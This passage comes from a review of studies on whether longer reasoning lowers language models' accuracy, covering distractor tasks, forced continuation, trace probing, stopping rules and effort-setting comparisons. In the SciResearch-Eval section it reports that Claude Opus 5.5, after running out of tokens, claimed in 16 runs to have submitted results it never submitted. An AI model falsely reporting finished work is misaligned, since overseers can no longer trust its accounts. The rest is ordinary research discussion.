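Gema and colleagues suspected that models overestimate the difficulty of a question when it resembles a hard problem from their training. To test this, they wrote trivial questions in the style of well-known puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the task is to give the number of rooms. The answer is 1, because the question mentions one room. The wording resembles the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for a chance that high.

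On these questions, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both designs. In their reasoning traces, the models typically began by noting that the problem resembled a famous paradox, then applied the complicated solution that the real paradox needs.

In the controlled design, adding distractors tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3, whereas in the ordinary counting task it made them less accurate. If distractors did harm simply by giving a model more to read, they should have lowered accuracy in both. Gema and colleagues argue that the extra sentences make the famous puzzle harder to recognize, so the model is less likely to recall the puzzle's solution and more likely to answer the actual question. They couldn't read o3's reasoning traces, so for that model the explanation is based only on how its accuracy changed.

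Recalling the wrong solution is a different failure from reasoning too long. In the natural design, o3's accuracy stayed fairly stable as its traces got longer, so it apparently made the mistake even in short ones. For Opus 4 and R1, longer reasoning seems to have made the mistake more common. A familiar solution would cause repeated runs to err in the same direction, as drift predicts.

Gema and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models more for recognizing known problems than for analyzing the question. If so, resemblance to a known problem could be the proxy that an explanation based on stronger optimization requires. The experiment did not compare models whose training differed in this respect, so it did not test this suggestion.

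### Predicting students' grades

Gema and colleagues used a public survey of students for a task closer to ordinary data analysis. The model had to predict a student's grade, on a scale of 0 to 10, from information such as stress level and hours of study, sleep and physical activity. The researchers measured error as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. Study hours had the highest correlation with grades of any feature, at 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

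One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and reported 9 hours of physical activity. The student's grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In the longest trace, Opus 4 treated exhaustion from physical activity as the main barrier to academic success.

As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions across the 500 students in the test also depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. In the controlled design, error clearly grew for four of the nine models: Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1. Qwen3-32B became more accurate, and the other four showed no clear trend.

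This result is stronger evidence for drift than a fall in accuracy would be, because noise predicts a different pattern. Suppose longer reasoning adds random error that has nothing to do with the students' features. Every correlation between a feature and the predictions then shrinks by the same factor:

new correlation = old correlation × √(V / (V + E))

V is the variance of the original predictions and E is the variance of the added error. If the two are equal, the factor is 0.71, so a correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.5 and one of 0.3 falls to 0.21. Random error can't make predictions follow sleep or stress more closely, so the model's errors must be systematic if that happens.

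When Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt, every model became more accurate, and longer reasoning stopped reducing accuracy for all of them except o3-mini. The reasoning traces show models looking for the most similar student and starting from that student's grade. In one case, the most similar student and the student whose grade was being predicted both had an 8.98. Opus 4 predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with long reasoning.

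Drift predicts this recovery. The model could still have been getting better at some other objective, such as giving a plausible account of a student's life, but nobody named such an objective beforehand or measured it.

Examples also strongly influence predictions when they are misleading. Gema and colleagues created data in which grades rise with study hours overall but fall with study hours within each group of students, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. The error was about 0.2 when the examples came from the same group as the student whose grade the model had to predict, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group. In both cases the error stayed about the same as reasoning traces grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens, so longer reasoning did not correct for the misleading examples.

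### Logic puzzles

The last capability task uses 200 zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people with their attributes from a list of clues. In one puzzle, eight people stand in a row, and the model has to find the Tennessee Titans supporter. Each person has a hobby, a sport, a football team and several other attributes. According to the clues, the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing, who is immediately to the left of the Titans supporter. The person in position 6 likes dancing, and the person in position 7 plays tennis and supports a different team.

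A response with 6,205 reasoning tokens correctly put the squash player in position 6, the person who likes fishing in position 7 and the Titans supporter in position 8. Another response, with 21,774 tokens, considered the same arrangement but rejected it because position 6 already had dancing and position 7 already had tennis. These didn't conflict, because dancing and fishing are hobbies while squash and tennis are sports. The model then answered 5.

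In the natural design, all nine models were less accurate in their longest responses than in their shortest. With 200 puzzles, the margin of error at each length is about 7 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so these declines must have been fairly large to count as inverse scaling. In the controlled design, none of the nine declined by the same standard. The three Claude models and o3-mini improved, and the results for the other five were noisy.

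Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may make models explore less aimlessly. Alternatively, early confusion may have made the traces longer. This is more plausible here than in the other tasks because the controlled design showed no decline.

The wrong answers may also be closer to random errors than to a consistent shift toward one wrong answer. Short responses tended to work through the clues in order, while long ones often tried every possible arrangement and doubted their own deductions. Gema and colleagues describe this as high variance in how models approach the same puzzle. They don't report whether the long responses to a given puzzle agree on a wrong answer, which would be a more direct test of whether the errors are random.

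The table counts the models that met the standard for inverse scaling in each design.

| Task | Controlled design | Natural design |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 of 9 (all Claude models) | 7 of 9 (all except o3-mini and o3) |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 of 9 (all Claude models) | 2 of 9 (Sonnet 4 and Opus 4) |
| Grades, no examples | 4 of 9 (Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1) | 2 of 9 (Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini) |
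| Grades, with examples | 1 of 9 (o3-mini) | 1 of 9 (o3-mini) |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Excluding the version with examples, performance declined in 10 of 36 combinations of model and task in the controlled design and 20 of 36 in the natural one. Zebra puzzles account for nearly half of those 20 declines. Asking for more reasoning, as the controlled design did, usually did not produce a clear decline, even on tasks meant to expose the problem.

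### Standard tests and misleading additions

On standard tests, Gema and colleagues found little or no inverse scaling. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 four sets of school arithmetic problems, and accuracy barely changed with the length of reasoning. One set, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the question, with numbers in a similar range. These sentences are simple, while the distractors in the counting task look like harder mathematics than the question. The models used fewer than 1,000 tokens on the arithmetic problems, so the results provide little evidence about very long reasoning.

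The same three models mostly improved or stayed level on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. In Memo Trap, where the model must give a famous quotation an unfamiliar ending, o3 and o4-mini did better with more reasoning. Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, but longer reasoning didn't lower its performance further. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't always make models rely more on memorized material, despite the results on the disguised paradoxes.

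In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text, which they call "noise", to 11 standard tests of reasoning, tool use, alignment and answering questions from retrieved documents. The most harmful additions were hard negatives, passages that seem relevant but don't help answer the question. With these, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0.

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of length by using the natural design on four of the tests, with and without hard negatives. Without hard negatives, longer answers were more accurate on Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on TauBench-Retail, which simulates customer service with software tools. Longer answers were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on BBEH-Mini, a set of logic problems. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on all four tests.

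Musique is probably the most relevant of the four to ordinary use. For most tests, the researchers had a language model write passages to make the question harder without changing its answer, but Musique already came with misleading documents. An assistant that searches the web or a company's files will also retrieve documents that look relevant but aren't. Still, confusion may again have made some of the answers longer.

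Lee and colleagues found some evidence for drift and some for noise. On Gema and colleagues' counting task, a small Qwen3 model gave much more weight to the distractor text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, which suggests the distractors pulled it toward particular mistakes. In a separate experiment, the model's next-token probabilities became more spread out as the number of distractors rose from zero to ten, which could make repeated runs differ more. However, this experiment varied the number of distractors, not the length of reasoning.

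Clearer instructions did little for two of the three models that Lee and colleagues trained. With hard negatives, a prompt designed to help the model find relevant information raised Qwen3-4B's average score only from 24.6 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and an additional reward for identifying the useful information in the trace raised it to 33.4. This pattern would fit either a flawed objective acquired in earlier training or a lack of practice at ignoring distractions. Because these are average scores, they don't show whether the additional reward also removed the decline with length.

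These experiments do not measure how often longer reasoning harms ordinary answers. Few people would ask a model to use 16,000 tokens to count two games. Gema and colleagues suggest that artificial tasks may understate the problem in more complex real situations. The tasks could also overstate it, because ordinary distractions are not usually written to mislead a model.

Longer reasoning can help a model on some trick questions and hurt it on others in the same collection. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped a model with questions about what people mean in social situations, but hurt it on some questions about physics and the scope of words, where its first answer was sometimes right. To estimate how often extra reasoning hurts in practice, researchers would need a representative sample of real requests, with answers to each at several reasoning lengths.

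## Does length cause the errors?

Gema and colleagues found that a model's longer traces were often less accurate than its shorter ones on the same question. But confusion may cause both the extra length and the wrong answer, in which case shortening the trace would not help.

Confusion alone could make long runs much less accurate than short ones. A hypothetical model gets confused in 20% of its runs on a question. The confused runs take 12,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time, while the other runs take 4,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. If a researcher takes five runs and ranks them by length, the shortest will be right 90% of the time and the longest about 50%. Length does no harm in this example, because stopping the confused runs at 4,000 tokens would leave them just as likely to be wrong.

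### What each kind of experiment can rule out

Comparing natural traces for the same question holds difficulty fixed, but it can't rule out confusion as the cause of the errors, because a model may get confused in one run and not in the next.

Requested budgets deal with this better because the experimenter chooses them before the run starts, so confusion during the run can't influence them. If average accuracy is clearly lower with a budget of 16,384 tokens than with 1,024, the request caused the drop. This holds only if researchers compare all the runs at one budget with all the runs at another. If they sort runs by the tokens actually used, the confused runs will again be concentrated among the longest.

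Besides lengthening the reasoning, an instruction to use 16,384 tokens may also suggest that the question is hard, and the model may then look for complications. The Claude models' decline on the counting task is therefore good evidence that asking for long reasoning can cause errors, but weaker evidence that length itself does.

With forced continuation, the experimenter extends every trace, whether or not the model was confused, so confusion can't explain a fall in average accuracy. But the inserted text, rather than the added length, could cause the fall. In ordinary traces, "wait" often comes before a correction, so adding it after a right answer may push the model to change that answer.

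Researchers can also probe a trace by stopping it at successive points and making the model answer from what it has written so far. This compares each trace with itself, so a run that was confused from the start, and wrong at every point, doesn't count as a loss. If researchers fix the stopping point in advance, the difference in accuracy between that point and the end measures the effect of the remaining reasoning. Many published figures instead use a stopping point chosen after seeing which answers were right, which exaggerates the harm.

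### Forcing a model to continue

The "Wait" experiments in *Does Thinking More always Help?* used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. On GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens per problem and got 82.2% right. As the researchers kept replacing the end of its reasoning with "Wait", accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% near 16,000. On MATH-500, which is harder, the same model's accuracy rose 1.5 points from its normal 83.2% and then fell to 78.3%.

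The added text did cause errors in this experiment. But accuracy peaked at about three times the model's normal length, so the model had been stopping slightly too early. Its lowest score came at more than forty times the normal length, which it would rarely reach on its own with such easy problems. The experiment didn't include larger models, which may behave differently.

In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the original value by 150%. His profit is $70,000. The model gave this answer at its normal length and again after 5,000 tokens, although by then it had written more than once that it might be making a mistake. After 12,000 tokens, it answered −$10,000.

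Another version of the experiment cut off each trace at an exact number of tokens, which can itself cause errors. The model correctly simplified √242 to 11√2 when given 256 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the trace ended while the model was factorizing 242 again, just after it had written "2" and a multiplication sign, and the model gave 2 as its answer. This mistake seems to come from the interruption, so accuracy at exact lengths reflects both interruption and overlong reasoning.

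*Does Thinking More always Help?* attributes the decline to noise. Its evidence is the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are and is zero if every answer is the same. On GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0.

This is weak evidence for noise, because the researchers sampled the answers from a single trace at a time. This measure would not distinguish traces that each lead firmly to a different answer from traces that all lead to the same wrong one.

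The entropy measure also seems to include differences in wording. Accuracy on MATH-500 was still 78.3% when entropy reached 3.0. If that entropy came only from differences in final answers, the wrong 22% would have to include more than a thousand different answers to a typical problem.

The researchers also split the same 16,000 tokens among separate traces, enough for about forty of normal length on GSM-8K. A majority vote among these traces raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal trace, to about 92%, while forcing one trace to continue lowered it by 11.8 points.

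The comparison is less informative about why the long trace fails. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, so the gain shows that the right answer was usually the most common at the normal length. Testing whether this was still true at 16,000 tokens would require a vote among forty long traces, which would use 640,000 tokens per problem.

### Following an answer through one trace

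*Thinking Past the Answer* probes traces that models wrote in the ordinary way, without an added "Wait". The researchers split each trace at its line breaks and, after each piece, added a sentence saying the model had suddenly found the answer. The model then had to state that answer. The researchers call it harmful overthinking when the model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one.

On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3 had the right answer at the end of 58.3% of its traces and at some point in 91.7%, so in a third of them it reached the right answer but didn't end with it. On GPQA, the figures were 55.8% and 77.9%. The AIME result is striking because the answers are whole numbers of up to three digits, which are hard to guess. However, the competition has only 30 problems, and the right number may appear in a trace as one of several candidates before the reasoning supports it.

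Guessing is a bigger problem on GPQA, where each question has four options. A model that made an independent random guess at ten points in its trace would have a 94% chance of picking the right option at least once.

The researchers argue that guessing isn't the main explanation. In their image-and-text tests, harmful overthinking occurred on 24% of solved open questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice ones, whereas lucky guesses should produce the opposite pattern. The argument is reasonable, but the two formats contain different questions, so differences in difficulty or trace length could also explain the gap.

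They also found that once a model had reached the right answer, its chance of still being right dropped to about 20% after roughly a hundred further steps. The confusion problem applies here too, because the average trace in their image-and-text tests had only 17 steps, and the rare traces that run for a hundred more are the ones most likely to be confused.

The researchers had another language model classify the errors in 4,842 traces in which a model abandoned a right answer, labeling each error as visual, logical or a miscalculation. Visual and logical errors were the most common, and miscalculations were not the largest group for any model on any test. In one example, a model counting bricks reached the right total of six, then misread part of the picture and changed its answer to five. In another, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed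 its answer to herring, although its own explanation implied that herring would increase.

In these examples, the answer changes after an identifiable mistake. The classification can't show how often this happens because the instructions required a category even for ambiguous cases. A model that changed its answer for no visible reason would still have been counted as making a logical error.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also links extended reasoning to abandoning correct answers, though confusion could explain some of the association. It found that each additional token helped less at higher budgets, and that the best length depended on the difficulty of the problem. Stopping at moderate budgets saved much of the computation and left accuracy about the same, which suggests that most of the later reasoning was wasteful rather than harmful.

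Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) published much more detailed measurements in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. Six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 16 reasoning traces for each of 963 questions. The researchers stopped each trace roughly every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each stop. Accuracy at the end of the trace was on average 9.0 points lower than at the point where the most answers were right. The drop ranged from 5.6 points for Qwen3-30B to 13.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

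The table gives averages over the six models. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Test | Right without reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Loss from best point to end | Share of tokens after best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13% | 67% | 4.9 points | 57% |
| MATH-500 | 69% | 95% | 1.8 points | 79% |
| GPQA | 37% | 63% | 17.0 points | 61% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26% | 62% | 12.4 points | 60% |

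Overall, reasoning raised scores on all four tests by much more than they later fell. The losses also weren't larger where the models wrote more tokens after the peak. On AIME, scores fell 5 points over roughly 7,500 extra tokens, while on GPQA they fell 17 points over about 3,500. If every extra token were equally likely to spoil a right answer, AIME should have had the larger loss.

Guan and colleagues also tracked how accuracy changed from one stop to the next. Early in a trace, it rose more often than it fell. Later, it usually stayed the same, and in some stretches it fell more often than it rose.

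Stronger optimization does not easily explain these losses. On mathematics and programming problems, reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, which is also what the tests measure. If extra tokens made a model better at earning that reward, it would keep its correct answers.

### Why the best stopping point looks better than it is

The 9-point average overstates the loss because researchers chose the best stop after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 30 stops, so further reasoning makes no difference. With 16 answers per stop, some stops will score above 50% by luck, and the highest score will average 75%. The trace will then appear to lose 25 points, on average, between its best stop and its end.

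Guan and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the number of answers per stop. With 4 answers the average loss was 11.07 points, with 8 it was 9.87, with 12 it was 9.34, and with 16 it was 9.03. These figures closely fit a simple formula:

measured loss ≈ 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers per stop

If the pattern continues, the loss would be about 7 points with an unlimited number of answers. This is only a rough extrapolation from four figures, but it suggests that about 2 of the 9 points are sampling error.

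Some exaggeration would remain even with perfect measurement. Suppose every trace switched repeatedly between right and wrong answers, while average accuracy stayed at 60% throughout. Almost every trace would be right at some point, so accuracy at each trace's best point would be close to 100%, and the apparent loss would be about 40 points. Yet stopping all the traces earlier would gain nothing, because 60% of them would be right at any length.

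A further calculation by Guan and colleagues shows the effect of real switching. They compared three ideal ways to limit reasoning with full reasoning, which scored 72%. Choosing the best stopping point for each trace raised the score to about 81%. Choosing one token limit per question, shared by all 16 traces, gave about 76%, and choosing only between full reasoning and none gave about 73%.

All three ideal methods rely on knowing the right answers, but the shared limit is a better measure of whether long reasoning hurts performance on a question, because it averages over many more answers and can't be adjusted to the fluctuations in each trace. By that measure, the loss is at most about 4 points. Much of the rest depends on stopping each trace when its answer happens to be right.

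### Stopping when the answer settles

A practical stopping rule has to work without knowing the right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* tested a simple one that ends the trace once the model's answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. If later reasoning did more harm than good, this should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Traces that lost a right answer |
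|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The last column is surprising, since a model has less time to abandon a right answer in a shorter trace. The likely reason is that models often leave a right answer and later return to it, and the rule stops some of them before they return. On these tests, then, the later reasoning corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong.

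The rule still saves computation. Stopping after two unchanged answers cut the number of steps by 70% and lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. But these results don't support the idea that models would generally be more accurate if they stopped sooner.

More sophisticated rules may do better. Guan and colleagues adapted a published method for each of their three ideal ways of limiting reasoning, and all three methods fell short of the ideal. One of them, ThinkBrake, stops when the model assigns nearly as much probability to ending the reasoning as to continuing it.

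### Choosing the shortest trace

Another fix is to have the model write several traces and prefer the short ones. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers to each question from four large open models. They excluded unfinished traces, which often loop endlessly. The table compares accuracy for the shortest, a random and the longest trace, averaged over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

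| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The largest gap between the shortest and longest traces, 34.5 points, is much bigger than most of the losses that probing found. But it comes from comparing natural traces, so confusion could explain some or all of it. The results fit this explanation. For three of the four models, choosing the longest trace lost about four to six times as many points as choosing the shortest gained, although the shortest and longest traces differed from the typical length by more similar amounts. If a minority of runs go badly wrong, the longest of 20 will usually be one of them, while most ordinary runs are already sound, so choosing the shortest gains little.

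Choosing the shortest trace didn't always help. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ's shortest traces scored 66.7%, while randomly chosen ones scored 72.3%. The relationship between length and accuracy also reverses across questions, because hard problems still need longer reasoning than easy ones.

Hassid and colleagues based a method on their finding. It runs several traces at once, stops the rest once three have finished, and takes a majority vote among those three. For the same number of tokens, it consistently beat an ordinary majority vote on the mathematics problems and was up to 33% faster.

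The success of selecting short traces doesn't show that length causes errors. Patients who leave hospital early are healthier on average than those who stay for weeks, but discharging everyone early would not make them healthier. Similarly, selecting short traces works even if length is only a sign of confusion. Cutting a long trace short doesn't remove the confusion, which may be why selecting short traces improved accuracy and stopping early did not.

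Hassid and colleagues tested this more directly by training two Qwen2.5 models on the shortest of several traces for each question. The models then reasoned more briefly and more accurately, while training on the longest traces made them reason for longer with no significant gain in accuracy. But the shorter traces also contained fewer places where the model abandoned one approach and went back to another, and fewer such reversals were associated with better results even when the researchers controlled for total length. The models may therefore have benefited from seeing fewer reversals.

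### Removing old reasoning from memory

If wrong turns are the problem, it might help to let the model continue reasoning but remove most of its earlier reasoning from view. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. A language model stores a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, and uses it to produce each new token. The paper's method, Min-Seek, adds "Wait" repeatedly, as in the earlier experiments, and treats the text after each "Wait" as a new thought. It keeps only the question, the first thought and the shortest later thought in the cache. The researchers chose the shortest because thoughts that follow a flawed path tend to be long.

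Min-Seek was compared with ordinary forced continuation on two small models distilled from R1, using five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. With ordinary continuation, which keeps the full record of the reasoning, accuracy peaked after two added thoughts, at 7% above the normal level for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 9% for the 7-billion-parameter one, then declined. With Min-Seek, accuracy settled at about 14% above normal for the smaller model and a little under 10% for the larger one after a hundred or more thoughts. These are relative gains, so 14% above an accuracy of 50% would be 57%.

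The difference for the larger model is small, and each model answered each question only once per setting. Averaging relative gains also gives the hardest test a lot of weight. If a model normally solves 9 of the 30 AIME problems, solving two more by luck raises its average gain over the five tests by more than 4 percentage points.

Min-Seek is also stable partly because it discards most of the extra reasoning. The smaller model answers directly from the trimmed record, so a new thought can affect its answer only if it is shorter than every extra thought before it. After many rounds, few thoughts meet that condition. The larger model writes one final thought before answering, but it also works from the trimmed record.

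The decline under ordinary forced continuation is therefore more informative than the stability under Min-Seek. Both methods make the model keep writing, but accuracy falls substantially only when the model can still attend to all its earlier reasoning. Metel and colleagues suggest that the model can no longer focus on one coherent line of argument among many repeated and contradictory thoughts. If they are right, those accumulated thoughts cause the harm, and a long trace with few wrong turns might do none.

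## Current models at different effort settings

Most studies that force or probe reasoning use small open models, because researchers need control over the reasoning trace. With commercial models, they usually compare effort settings instead. This avoids confused runs, but a higher setting can also change tool use and answer length, and companies don't publish how their settings work.

### Physics experiments with a flawed simulator

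*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested different effort settings on some of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In each task, an AI agent measures how a plate of unknown material conducts heat, stores it and loses it to the air. The agent sees the results of one heating experiment, designs up to four more, and fits a simulator to the data. For each property, it then reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

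The effort test had 66 tasks. In 38 of them, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate, so its best fit can look very good and still give the wrong properties. After a small pilot, Weston and colleagues registered predictions that Opus 5.5 would do better at maximum effort than at its default, and that at maximum effort it would do no worse than Astra at Astra's default. The results supported both predictions, although support for the second means only that the test detected no difference between the two models.

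The table covers the 38 tasks with missing physics. Some settings had three runs per task and others only one.

| Model | Effort setting | Ranges containing the true value | Median tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | default | 62% | 3,500 |
| | high | 76% | 5,100 |
| | xhigh | 97% | 47,200 |
| | max | 93% | 75,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | default | 94% | 3,300 |
| | max | 100% | 19,200 |
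| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 80% | 2,800 |
| | medium | 85% | 4,100 |
| | default | 99% | 20,800 |
| | max | 98% | 98,300 |

A model could raise these percentages by reporting very wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues also used a score that adds the width of a range to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, both on a logarithmic scale. On this score, Opus 5.5 was 23 times better at max effort than at its default, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 33. The scores of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 improved by factors of 7.7 and 11, and Astra's by a factor of 2.1.

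Two results in the table look like inverse scaling at the top of the range, but the experiment's token limit may have contributed to them. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse at max than at xhigh, and Fable 5.2's score was 1.4 times worse at max than at its default. Each run was limited to a total of 600,000 input tokens, and long reasoning uses these up quickly because each turn re-sends the whole conversation. At max, Opus 5.5 reached the limit in 33 of 198 runs and then failed to submit its results, which counted as misses. In 16 of those runs, it claimed to have submitted them.

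When Weston and colleagues reran the 33 cases with twice the allowance, 22 ended in a submission. The share of ranges containing the true value rose to 99%, and max and xhigh no longer differed detectably. Fable 5.2 reached the limit in 60 of its 66 runs at max, so its small decline may have the same cause. Anyone comparing effort settings under a fixed limit on tokens, time or turns could mistake the effect of reaching that limit for overthinking.

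The gains seem to come from better reasoning about the problem. Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of runs at its default, 65% at high and 93% at max. It also set aside some of its data more often, basing its final estimates on a single experiment in 39% of runs at its default and 99% at max. Instructions helped much less. Telling Opus 5.5 to widen its ranges had no effect, and describing Astra's strategy to it made its score 2.5 times better but raised the share of ranges containing the true value by only 4 percentage points.

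More reasoning did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B, showed no detectable change at their highest settings. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Muse wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as many tokens at those settings, so their results are weak evidence about much longer reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B is a better example because it wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus 5.5 at max, yet only 38% of its ranges contained the true value.

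### Long chains and reworded questions

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) also found that more effort brought large gains but did not remove one failure. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order, and asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. Each question had an equivalent version that turned some statements around, for example into "Bob is behind Amy". They tested 200 pairs of questions for each number of names.

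With 4 to 1,024 names, accuracy on the original questions rose from 77.1% with no reasoning to 97.7% at low effort and 99.9% at high. The reworded versions improved almost as much, from 82.6% to 99.4%. With 2,048 names, the two versions gave very different results:

| Effort | Original questions | Reworded questions | Tokens, original | Tokens, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 0 | 0 |
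| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 3,623 | 910 |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 10,230 | 7,412 |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 15,130 | 16,641 |

The model's 16,641 tokens of reasoning don't seem to have improved its accuracy on the reworded questions. The drop from 67.5% with no reasoning to 65.0% at high effort is only five questions, which could easily be chance. The drop to 53.0% at low effort is 29 questions and probably isn't chance. The model seems to have answered too early at low effort rather than overthought, because it wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens about more than 2,000 statements, and accuracy rose again at medium and high effort.

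Jiang and Zhai also report how often the model gave the same answer to both versions of a question, and this makes it possible to check whether the errors were random. They correct this agreement for chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = q² + (1 − q)²

Here q is the share of "yes" answers. At high effort, agreement was 67% and corrected agreement was 0.21, which implies that about 70% of all the answers were the same word. On the original questions, 94% of the answers were correct, so if half of the right answers are "yes", as in the rest of the study, the more common word made up at most 56% of the answers there. To bring the average to 70%, it must have made up about 85% of the answers to the reworded questions. Accuracy on those was 65%, so nearly all the wrong answers must have been the more common word.

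So GPT-5.4 appears to have given one default answer when it couldn't work out a reworded question. Random guesses would have split about evenly between "yes" and "no". This doesn't explain why the rewording was so difficult. Length alone may not have caused the failure, because Jiang and Zhai also presented the questions with 2,048 names differently from the shorter ones.

### Small differences on word meanings and web research

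On some tasks, current models do about equally well at every effort setting. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) ran seven commercial models at several effort levels on 4,861 items. The models had to choose the dictionary sense of a word in context, such as whether the "fields" around a country church are enclosed farmland or an open plain.

GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at xhigh, which cost about twice as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also gained less than a point between their lowest and highest settings. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 92.2% to 91.8% (about 19 items), and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9% (about 10 items). The 95% confidence intervals for the best models extend about 0.6 points either way, so there is little reason to treat either decline as real.

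GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model, rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. This fits the prediction that more capable models need fewer steps, but the stronger models also had less room to improve. Some of their answers that were marked wrong may also be defensible. Philippov and colleagues had three professional lexicographers review 363 disputed items, and all three chose the same sense for only 124, so longer reasoning can't be expected to settle the rest.

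Web research produced the most widely applicable claim that high effort hurts. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, ran models on more than 150 tasks such as finding datasets and checking facts. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, reported that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse at high effort than at low. A follow-up, *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (Mühlbacher, 2026), added Claude Sonnet 4.6:

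| Model | Low effort | High effort | Change | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | +1.9 | $0.24 → $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | +4.5 | $0.27 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | −0.1 | $0.31 → $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 | $0.25 → $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | −2.0 | $0.05 → $0.14 |

The first article describes GPT-5's loss as 3 points, but its table shows 1.5 points, or 3% of the original score. Neither article gives confidence intervals. If each of 150 tasks is scored as right or wrong, and changing the effort setting changes the outcome on 10% of them, the difference between two equally good settings would have a standard error of 2.6 points. By this estimate, the losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash and the gain for Opus 4.6 are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for Sonnet 4.6 is more suggestive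 but not conclusive.

GPT-5's score fell at both steps, from 49.6% to 48.6% at medium effort and then to 48.1%. This is slightly stronger evidence than a single drop, but three scores with no underlying trend would appear in this order by chance one time in six.

Mühlbacher suggests that models with a larger reasoning budget doubt good early findings and pursue sources that are less and less useful. This is plausible, but the articles don't test it, and the effort setting may also have changed how the models searched. For Opus 4.5, high effort raised the cost by 48% while the estimated running time fell from 159 to 140 seconds. The estimate depends on both the number of steps and the time per step, so the model may have searched fewer times and thought more about each result. If so, even a reliable drop in performance at high effort could be caused by less searching rather than longer thinking.

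### Reasoning about images

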